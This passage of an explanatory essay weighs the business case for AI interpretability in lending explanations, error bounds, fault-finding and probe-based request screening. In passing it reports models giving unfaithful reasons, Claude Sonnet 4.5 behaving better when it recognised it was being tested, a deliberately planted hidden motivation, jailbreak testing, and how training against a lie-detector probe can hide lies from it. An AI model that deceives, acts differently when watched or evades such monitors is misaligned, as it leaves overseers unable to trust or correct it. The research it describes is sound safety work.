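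The lender could instead give Ruth's whole file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The model refuses her and writes that her debt is high relative to her income and that she has not been in her job for long. These reasons read as well as the scorecard's. An analyst then changes only Ruth's address, to a street across town, and runs the file ten times. The model approves her nine times. When the analyst restores the old address and cuts her debt payments to 30% of income, the model refuses her every time. The address was a principal reason for the refusal, so a notice that leaves it out is inaccurate.

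Language models do produce explanations like this. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but better writing alone wouldn't make a newer model's stated reasons true. The lender would still need other evidence to check them.

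Interpretability might provide that evidence. In the third system, the lender receives the same refusal along with a list of the features that were most active while the model read Ruth's file. The features are labelled "heavy debt", "recent job change", "formal letter" and "poor neighbourhood". The list alone doesn't explain the refusal. A feature can be active just because the file mentions its subject, so "formal letter", for example, may have had no effect on the decision.

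The lender, or more likely the model's maker, can test each feature by turning it down and running the model again. Say the model had an 82% chance of refusing Ruth. Turning down "heavy debt" alone reduces that to 76%, "recent job change" to 79%, and "poor neighbourhood" to 31%. This is much better evidence of the model's reasons than its own account, which left out the neighbourhood.

It might still fail the accuracy rule. By Amodei's figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the main cause of Ruth's refusal was among the rest, it would not be on the list, and the lender would unknowingly omit a principal reason. The labels can also be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "poor neighbourhood" might respond to apartment numbers. Tracing circuits, the groups of connected features a model uses to work towards an answer, would explain the cause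 more fully. But Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by a manual process, and expected millions to exist in a model.

The analyst had already found the problem with the address by changing the address. Features would be most useful for causes that nobody thinks to test. Amodei mentions a feature that responds to "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". If the hesitant tone of Ruth's covering letter had decided the outcome, an analyst would never have discovered it by varying her income and debts, but might have with a list of features. The lender would then have to disclose that reason in a notice, where it would look odd, so most lenders would probably prefer to stop giving the model covering letters.

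### Cheaper ways to give a true reason

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable to begin with instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation which simplifies a model must sometimes be wrong about it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, a lender could discard the model and use the explanation to make decisions. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and the lender doesn't know which applicants those are.

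Rudin argues from evidence that transparent models often lose little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income, debts and missed payments. In one of her best examples, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in 2018 to explain opaque models trained on home-equity loan applications. Rudin's team submitted a transparent model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. If results like this hold across mortgage lending, a lender gains little by replacing its scorecard with a language model, so it doesn't need anyone to explain one.

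Rudin's case is weaker when the evidence is letters, contracts and business plans, because a scorecard can't process free text. Some lenders will also have opaque models that are more accurate. These lenders can use attribution methods, which estimate, after the model has produced an output, how much each input contributed to it.

The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The user starts from an average applicant, adds the real applicant's factors one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The contribution of a factor is its average change over every possible order. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 20% chance of refusal. With Ruth's debt alone the chance is 50%, with her short time in the job alone it is 30%, and with both it is 80%. Then:

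- Debt: (50 − 20) = 30 points if added first, (80 − 30) = 50 if added second, for an average of 40.
- Time in job: (30 − 20) = 10 points if added first, (80 − 50) = 30 if added second, for an average of 20.

The two contributions add up to exactly 60 points, the difference between Ruth and the average applicant. This result closely resembles the comparisons with averages that the CFPB describes, so a lender can reasonably argue that SHAP is an acceptable method. Like LIME, SHAP needs no access to the model's internals.

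SHAP has faults of its own. A different choice of "average applicant" can change the ranking, and the procedure may test the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Twenty factors produce more than a million combinations, so programs often estimate the result rather than calculate it exactly. With a long file, the lender would first have to group thousands of words into factors that mean something in a notice. Interpretability could therefore have an advantage when a language model decides directly from documents, but lenders already have usable methods for ordinary credit data.

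A lender can also split the work between a language model and a scorecard. The model reads Ruth's payslips and bank statements and fills in a form with her income, debts and employment dates. The scorecard then makes the decision and provides the reasons for it. If the model misreads a monthly income of $6,200 as $2,600, the notice will give insufficient income as the reason. That accurately describes why the scorecard rejected her, and anyone can find the model's mistake by checking the payslip. This arrangement suits Anthropic because it can sell the lender tokens for reading the documents without having to explain the model's activations.

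The law gives lenders another reason to prefer familiar methods. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the statute protects lenders who act in good faith on the CFPB's official rules and interpretations, even if a court later rejects them. A lender has a strong claim to that protection if it selects reasons by one of the two methods in the official commentary, but if it relied on a list of features, it would first have to show that its method gives substantially similar results.

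### Who pays for explained decisions

Lenders already pay for decisions that come with reasons. When a lender uses a credit score in refusing credit, US law requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries are among them). The lender must also give its reasons for the refusal itself. FICO supplies codes for the key factors with its scores, and Zest AI, which builds machine-learning credit models for lenders, includes reasons for refusals in its product. Neither company has to identify features inside a language model to provide these explanations.

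Mortgage lenders have also used automated underwriting for decades, according to Liput, who runs a company that sells them risk-management tools. He advises lenders considering a new AI platform to ask hard questions about explainability, and to document how they turn the model's outputs into reasons so that reviewers can check the reasoning independently. A vendor with good answers might well win a contract. But Claude's ordinary customers receive text, not activations, so a bank's reviewers could not repeat a feature analysis. They would have to trust Anthropic's analysis or get special access.

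Amodei named no lender or insurer that had bought, or asked for, decisions explained by a model's internals. One might expect to find such explanations in Claude for Financial Services, which Anthropic launched in July 2025. Anthropic presented it mainly as a tool for research and analysis, such as studying markets and doing due diligence on investments. It linked Claude's answers to the source documents so that an analyst could check a figure. These links are a useful kind of explanation for an analyst, but they show where a number came from, not why the model reached its conclusion, and Anthropic can provide them without interpretability research.

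## Winning customers who need predictable models

Most businesses have no legal duty to explain what their software does, but Amodei's broader claim still applies to them. He says interpretability could make models usable for high-stakes work by putting a bound on their errors.

### What a bound on errors promises

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read doctors' orders and set patients' IV pumps. The supplier reports that the model got 99.9% of doses right in tests on past orders, but the hospital wants a promise that it will get future doses right.

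A bound is a promise of this kind. It can limit how often errors happen, for example to one wrong dose in 10,000 orders, or how large they are, as with the bank's mispriced loans. The supplier has to say what counts as an error and which cases the promise covers. If the hospital's bound covers only typed orders for adults, it doesn't limit errors on a handwritten order for a newborn.

### How far testing can go

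The hospital could run the model on old orders for which its pharmacists know the right dose. Say it tries 3,000 and finds no errors. The model may be perfect, or it may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual 95% standard, the hospital can rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a hospital that handles 200,000 orders a year could still get up to 200 wrong doses.

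Ruling out rarer failures quickly becomes expensive. The last column assumes that a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 100,000 hours |

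The trials in the last row would take about 50 years of full-time work. One failure would raise the number of trials needed by more than half, and the hospital would have to start again whenever it moved to a new version of the model.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long ago. Regulators want an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not establish software reliability at this level. Engineers therefore also examine the design, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and add backup systems. This is a good precedent for Amodei's argument, because these engineers look inside the software when testing isn't enough.

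The arithmetic also holds only if the test orders resemble the real ones. If all 3,000 came from weekday clinics, they provide little evidence about the emergency department at night. Attackers are an even bigger problem because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a person who finds it can use it repeatedly. Amodei writes that the only way to discover such a "jailbreak" is to find it empirically.

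Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic has told investors. The New Republic quotes another passage of the share registration, in which the company warned that it may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model and may then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense.

Even a low failure rate can be too high when a model works through many steps without supervision. If each step fails once in 1,000 times and any failure ruins the job, a 200-step job fails about 18% of the time.

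### What an explanation from inside would have to prove

Suppose researchers trace how the model sets a dose and find a group of features that reads the number in the order, converts the units and writes the result. Turning the group off makes the doses wrong, so the model evidently uses it. But another part of the model might take over when the order is in Spanish or the patient is a newborn. To give the hospital a bound, the researchers would have to show that the group sets the dose correctly on every order the promise covers and that nothing else in the model can override it.

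If they check this by running 3,000 orders and watching the features, the rule of three still applies to their result. It also applies to a probe that flags wrong doses, because its developers can only estimate how often it misses one by testing it on examples. Interpretability avoids this limit only if it leads to a proof that covers untested inputs.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues produced proofs like this for 151 tiny networks they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Each proof guaranteed a minimum level of accuracy. Running every possible input can also prove this, but it quickly becomes impractical as models grow. The researchers wrote much shorter proofs by working out how the networks found the largest number, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. However, small unexplained errors added up and weakened the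 guarantee.

This supports the principle behind Amodei's claim, but a strict bound is much harder to prove for a production language model. Any unexplained part of the model could override the rest, so the proof needs a nearly complete account of whatever can affect the answer. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking a complete account. A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for "the largest number" but not for "a sound summary of this contract". Knowing more about the model's activations wouldn't supply that definition.

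Amodei's own target for 2027 is to detect "most" problems, which is more modest than setting a bound on them. A buyer worried about rare disasters would also want to know about the problems that go undetected.

Interpretability could still make testing more productive. Doctors sometimes write "10U" for ten units of insulin, and a hurried reader can mistake the U for a zero and give 100 units. If the model's internal features suggested that it was making the same mistake, testers could write 3,000 orders with that abbreviation instead of waiting for a few to turn up at random. The model would be better tested, though the hospital would have no guarantee against errors.

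### Buyers who limited the damage another way

The hospital can also limit overdoses more simply, by using pumps that cannot deliver more than a set maximum of each drug, whatever dose the model specifies. The model could still give too little or choose the wrong drug, but the pump limits one of the worst errors, and nobody has to understand the model for it to work.

Banks took a similar approach to card fraud. In 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, a fraud-detection system based on neural networks, and card issuers adopted it widely. A bank can usually fix a wrongly blocked payment with a phone call, and the loss from a missed fraud rarely exceeds the card's limit. The banks could work out what errors would cost them without knowing why the network made each one.

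The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to screen diabetic patients for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA's announcement cited a trial of 900 patients, in which the system correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. Its developers had built in detectors for particular kinds of damage to the retina, so it was not completely opaque. But the FDA accepted an error rate of more than one in ten, which suggests that a known error rate can be enough when many patients would otherwise go unscreened.

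Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models and built a system around Claude to compile reports on clinical trials. The work used to take 12 to 15 weeks and now takes 10 to 15 minutes. This is important work in a heavily regulated industry, but staff can check a report before anyone acts on it.

Anthropic has been more cautious than its government customer about at least one high-stakes use of its models. Amodei has fought with the Trump administration over their use in autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know*.

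None of this disproves Amodei's claim that companies leave AI out of many applications, because successful deployments don't show how many buyers stayed away or why. But they suggest that the customers Anthropic could win by bounding its models' errors are mainly those who can't easily catch an error or limit the damage.

### What banks, insurers and buyers ask for

Bank regulators have had to decide what evidence is good enough for a model that a bank can't inspect. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued what was the main US guidance for more than a decade. They told banks to get test results and evidence about the design from a model's supplier. They also recognised that suppliers might withhold code and technical details, in which case banks might have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and on comparisons with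 other models. Anthropic could have offered interpretability findings as evidence about the design, but the guidance allowed banks to do without them.

Insurance can cap a buyer's losses from a model's errors even when nobody can put a limit on the errors themselves. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. To set a price, it has to estimate how likely a system is to fall short, which it can do from the system's past performance on data. Better knowledge of a model's internals might lower the premium if it made that estimate more certain. The lower premium would be a measurable commercial benefit, though it would go first to whoever paid for the policy.

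Some of the unpredictability that worries buyers has nothing to do with how a model works. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service tomorrow. The figure comes from a 2026 poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software to businesses that use AI. That summer, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and switched the models off for everyone. One software executive quoted by ITPro advises buyers to ask suppliers what they themselves depend on and how much notice they give before a major model change.

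### What business buyers say decides their choice

Many of the best-known surveys of AI buyers come from investors in the companies being compared. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, reported in 2024 that when organisations switch to a new model, 46% cite security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

This is the most favourable survey result for Anthropic's account of its success, since security and safety came first. But the four answers are all within five points of each other, and "security" may mean keeping company data private. Buyers who wanted to know what happens inside the model might have chosen the same answer, so the survey can't distinguish them from the others who chose it.

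By 2025, the reported reasons for choosing a model were mostly about performance. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* says coding was the first use to bring businesses a clear return, and that developers kept choosing the newest models even as older ones became cheaper. It puts Claude's share of the enterprise market at 32% in mid-2025, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. Kahn attributes very similar figures to Menlo and notes that OpenAI disputes their reliability.

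The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, has the opposite interest because it has invested in OpenAI. In 2025 it surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and found that they combined models from several suppliers to get the best mix of performance and cost. The Decoder reports that in the firm's next survey, of 100 executives at large companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Menlo's figures on market share put Anthropic ahead, while a16z's figures on the number of companies using each supplier's models put OpenAI ahead. Each result favors the company that the investor backs, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

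In the same survey, 54% of respondents said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI. a16z lists "higher trust through accuracy" among the reasons they gave. This matters for Amodei's argument because these buyers came to trust the models more without learning more about what happened inside them. TechRadar reports from the survey that the specific use case matters most when a company chooses a model.

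All these surveys are limited as evidence about high-stakes work because they mostly describe how businesses choose between models they are willing to use. A hospital that refuses to use any language model, because nobody can bound its errors, can't give a reason for switching from one to another.

### Reputation, reliability and understanding

A bank that says it trusts Claude might mean that Claude has a reputation for safety, because Anthropic seems responsible and the model refuses dangerous requests. It might mean that Claude was reliable when tested, for example by extracting the right figures from 995 of 1,000 documents. Or it might mean that somebody can explain how Claude finds the figures. Only this last kind of trust requires interpretability.

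Some testing supports Anthropic's reputation. A March 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, described by The New Republic, found that Claude was one of two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help users plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade them. The researchers could establish this from the chatbots' replies.

A model can be safe in this sense and still perform poorly. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude in charge of vending machines at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Kahn, Claude directed payments to an account that didn't exist, stocked tungsten cubes, and offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers.

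Accounts of Anthropic's business often fail to distinguish between these qualities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, writes that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models "more reliable and controllable". That may well be true, but in an earlier article he attributes Claude's security to training on written principles, removing dangerous material from the training data, AI models that screen prompts and replies, and staff who attack the system to find weaknesses. As he describes them, none of these measures involves reading activations.

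### Two explanations for Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's executives say that safety and commercial success go together. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, for example by rarely making things up and by doing what they ask. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei says that enterprises want reliable systems for valuable work such as software development and research.

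The best evidence for this account comes from Salesforce, a business software company. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, says customers pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. Demand was especially strong in finance and health care, where, if Amodei is right, customers should worry most about errors. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support the customers' impression. So Claude's safe behaviour, which outsiders could measure, probably won Anthropic some business in cautious industries.

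Kahn himself reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that Anthropic wins enterprise customers largely because Claude outperforms its rivals on tasks businesses care about, particularly coding. Figma, which makes design software, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that generates working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft, although a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work after finding that it performed better. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* also credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting a steady stream of enterprise customers.

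The timing favours this explanation. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks which of its business customers pay for each AI company's products. VentureBeat reports that, by Ramp's count, Anthropic's share rose from 7.94% in April 2025 to 34.44% a year later. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* puts OpenAI at 32.3% that month. Anthropic had presented itself as the safety-focused company since its founding, and Golden Gate Claude was almost a year old when the surge began. Claude Code, the programming tool Anthropic launched in February 2025, was newer, and VentureBeat credits it with much of the growth. Ramp's data don't show why customers chose Anthropic, so they can't prove the explanation, but they make it hard to credit the surge to a reputation Anthropic already had.

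Anthropic also told investors that people who have seen Claude's value for themselves become advocates at work, and that use then spreads to their teams and the whole organisation. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, a group of existing customers who had spent $100 one year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, when they had a year of results to judge Claude by.

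Easy access also helped Anthropic win customers. Amazon built Claude into its cloud service, where many companies already keep their data, and cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The two explanations overlap, because a programmer whose code runs the first time will call Claude both capable and reliable. Kahn found that most enterprises would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, so they do appear willing to pay extra for measured reliability. Interpretability could have contributed to that extra revenue if Anthropic's researchers had used it to find and fix faults in Claude. Customers would then have paid for a model that made fewer mistakes, whether or not they knew interpretability had helped.

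## Fixing and monitoring a company's own models at lower cost

Anthropic can profit from interpretability without selling it, so the profit doesn't depend on customers asking for it or regulators accepting it. If Anthropic's researchers find a fault in Claude sooner by reading activations, the company spends less on the search and releases a better model. If a probe can take over most of the screening of customers' requests from a second model, the company also spends less on computing.

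### Tracing a fault to its training data

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English requests in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers looked for the cause.

The researchers ran natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, on conversations in which the language had switched. In one, the user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The sentences repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian, even for words that came before "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian.

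To check whether the autoencoder was simply prone to mentioning foreign languages, the researchers counted the languages named in its descriptions for five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently named the language Claude eventually used, starting well before Claude wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

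This suggested a fault in the example conversations used for training. Suppose someone translates a Russian question into English but leaves the answer in Russian. A model trained on enough of these pairs will learn that some English questions have Russian answers, and that small hints in the question show which ones. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

Anthropic credits the autoencoders with helping to find the data. Its announcement doesn't describe the repair, though the obvious one is to correct or delete the bad pairs and train again. It also leaves out how long the search took and would have taken without the tool, so outsiders can't put a value on the time saved.

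A short program could have found this fault more cheaply by comparing the language of each question in the training data with the language of its answer. An engineer who saw Russian replies to English questions might well have thought of this check on the first day. Examining activations should be more useful when the cause of a fault doesn't resemble the symptom.

A second case from the same model is closer to this. The researchers asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. A customer who relies on Claude to run software needs to know what the software returned, even when it is wrong.

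The reply alone couldn't show whether Claude had missed the tool's result or had read it and used its own answer instead. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. The graphs showed that Claude drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own. An engineer who knows this can work on how Claude handles disagreement between its own answer and a tool's, rather than on how it reads tool results.

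Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the autoencoder to generate hypotheses and then testing them with other methods. Because its descriptions often contain wrong details, the researchers look for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs across several neighbouring words.

Interpretability could save a lot of money if it prevents a wasted round of training. Suppose one stage of training costs $5 million and a fault appears at the end. If the engineers guess the wrong cause and train again, they spend another $5 million and still have the fault. An interpretability reading that ruled out the wrong guess would save that money and avoid several weeks' delay to a new model. Neither company has published figures for a case like this.

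### How often the method finds a planted fault

Anthropic also tested the autoencoders on a fault it had created. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI agent acting as an auditor then had to work out what the motivation was.

Anthropic reports that auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

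A low success rate is less of a problem when a company can repeat the audit cheaply. If each attempt were independent, 18 attempts at a 12% success rate would give a 90% chance of at least one right answer. At 3%, it would take 76 attempts to reach those odds. But the same agent will tend to repeat its mistakes, and someone would have to pick out the right answers, which would be about two of the 18 at the 12% rate.

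The auditors in this comparison also had no access to the data that implanted the motivation. In earlier experiments, an auditor won by using other interpretability tools to trace the behaviour back to that data. A company investigating its own model normally has the data, so it may gain less from the autoencoders than the comparison suggests. Anthropic replies that the bad data may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible.

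### How a probe screens requests

Companies that sell access to AI models also have to screen for dangerous uses, such as requests for help making chemical or biological weapons. Usually a second language model reads the conversation, which is expensive because the company has to run both models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they protected. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals.

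A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave most of this work to a probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe scores how harmful the exchange looks by taking a weighted sum of the activations that the model's layers already produce as it writes each token.

The researchers use two of Google's open Gemma models to compare the computation needed by a probe and by a separate, smaller model. The larger Gemma model has 46 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, or 188,416 numbers in all. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, about 377,000 operations. Running the same token through the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

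A probe that judged each token separately would raise too many false alarms, because a harmless answer can contain one token with an unusually high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained theirs on the average score over 16 tokens. Their training examples were labelled harmful or harmless only as a whole, but two conversations can open with the same innocent chemistry question before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening. The researchers gave more weight to the moments when the probe was most confident of harm, which let it score the opening as harmless.

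In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get dangerous information, the probe performed better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback for a company that sells to laboratories.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Anthropic tested the system alongside the live service on customers' use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of the traffic for refusal.

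### What the probe saved

If running a model for a group of customers costs $1 million, the filter would add $237,000 at the 2025 rate. The table uses the relative costs Cunningham and colleagues measured for their later designs. The dollar figures are approximate because the 23.7% comes from an earlier version of the filter.

| Filter design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Cost per $1 million of model use | Refusals per million requests |
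|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | $237,000 | 730 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | $355,500 | 380 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | $65,900 | 360 |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | $8,300 | 500 |

The final design costs about $229,000 less than the first, but not all of the saving came from interpretability. Anthropic had already saved $171,000 by using two stages, newer models and more efficient software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces two-stage screening to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first stage used little computation and rejected most of the candidates.

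The probe saved the remaining $58,000 because it costs almost nothing to run and passes less traffic on to the larger classifier. Suppose the larger classifier would cost $100 to process all the traffic. The small classifier would process it for a third of that, $33, and pass on 10%, which adds $10 for a total of $43. The probe passes on 5.5%, so the total is about $5.50, an eighth as much.

A saving of $58,000 on $1 million of model use is nearly 6%, and at the same rate a company would save $58 million on $1 billion. This is the clearest financial benefit of reading activations that any of the companies has documented, and it doesn't depend on what customers think about interpretability.

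The probe design also refuses more requests than the two-stage design without a probe, 500 per million against 360. If each request costs a cent to run, $1 million pays for 100 million requests, which would include 14,000 extra refusals. The saving works out to about $4 per extra refusal. Some of these refusals will be correct, but if they cost Anthropic an average of more than $4 each in lost business, the probe loses money at that setting.

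The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The fairer comparison is probably with the 0.073% it reports for the older type of system on production traffic.

Testers found one serious gap that let dangerous requests through in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage design without a probe. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement could easily be luck, which isn't a concern for the cost figures.

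Google DeepMind reached a similar design independently. Its researchers built probes to detect people misusing Gemini for cyberattacks, and the best ones matched classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, this work informed the probes Google now runs in its products. Existing types of probe did poorly when conversations were much longer than their training examples, so the team had to develop new types. A probe also reads the activations of one model, so the company must train a new probe for each new model, whereas it can often keep using a classifier that reads text.

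### The expensive method that lost to the cheap one

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. The team expected them to produce better filters than simple probes, which can pick up on accidental differences such as spelling or tone. A classifier built from a few recognisable features should be less likely to rely on such differences, and so should work better on unfamiliar text.

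In results the team published in March 2025, ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built on features did, including on text unlike the training examples. Looking back that December, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that the prediction had been largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. One likely reason is that they reproduce activations imperfectly, so a classifier built on their features lacks some of the information available to a probe, which uses the original activations.

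The same thing happened when Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had fallen to 0%, but researchers noticed that the model often recognised it was being tested. When they subtracted the pattern of activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The finding was valuable because Anthropic could otherwise have released the model with a badly mistaken idea of its safety. But the pattern that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

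Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the results didn't justify the field's level of investment. Nanda, Smith and colleagues there still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. But they think researchers who already know what they want to detect are better off collecting examples and training a simple detector.

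This was part of the team's shift to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers now choose a task on which they can measure success and start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop a new method only when those fail. A product manager would approve of this rule because it requires each new method to do better than a cheaper one.

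### Whether a probe counts as understanding

The probe makes the filter cheaper, but it hasn't achieved the more ambitious goal in Amodei's 2025 essay. He wrote that if developers could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Anthropic learned how well its new filter worked by having testers attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours.

Astral Codex Ten's guide to these tools, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" and says it teaches very little about how AI works. When a probe flags a conversation about nerve agents, Anthropic learns that the activations resemble those in earlier harmful conversations. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how Claude interpreted the question or what led it to answer.

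Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear classifier probes in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, so the savings from probes can't be a direct return on the company's later work to map millions of features.

Interpretability research arguably still deserves some of the credit. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the design of Anthropic's probe, was also the first author of a 2023 paper that helped introduce sparse autoencoders for language models. The research taught people to work with activations, and some of them later built the filter. Nanda, Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about their own team. They say that what they now propose isn't really mechanistic interpretability, but they believe the skills transfer and don't much care about the name.

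An investor has a little more reason to care, because a company could probably have achieved the savings in the table by hiring a few engineers to train probes. The filter is therefore good evidence for employing people who can read activations, but weak evidence for funding a complete map of the model.

### Why the readings can't simply become a training target

Amodei warns against training models on interpretability readings. This rules out the most obvious use of a probe that scores answers, which is to train a model on its scores. Training this way would be very attractive because companies pay people to judge answers, and a probe could score every answer at almost no cost.

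Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and a probe catches 90 of those lies. The company penalises the model during training each time the probe fires, and afterwards the probe catches only 5 lies per 1,000 answers. This 94% drop in detected lies doesn't show that lying fell by 94%, because the model might still tell 80 lies, 75 of them involving activations that the probe doesn't recognise.

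This can happen without the model planning anything. Astral Codex Ten uses the concept "cat" as an example. Training rewards the model for predicting text, which is easier if it can represent cats, and penalises the pattern of activations that the probe detects. The easiest way to satisfy both demands is to store "cat" somewhere else. If the company applies the penalty only after the model is fully trained, the concept is harder to move, but the model may use related concepts that the probe missed instead. Penalising those as well starts to damage whatever else depends on them.

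Experiments in 2025 found that training a model against a lie detector could make it more honest, provided that the detector caught a high share of the lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. A company would still need another way to check that its model had become more honest.

The uses described so far mostly avoid the problem. Anthropic's filter acts on Claude's output, and Claude's parameters don't change in response to the score. In the language-switching case, the readings pointed to bad training data, and correcting the data removes the cause. But a company could still run into the same problem gradually. If engineers retrain a model ten times and release the version with the cleanest readings, they favour versions whose faults don't show up in the readings. To guard against that, the company would have to reserve some of its tools for a final check and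 keep them away from the engineers who make the repairs. This costs money and gives up part of the tools' benefit.

### The objection that this is capability work

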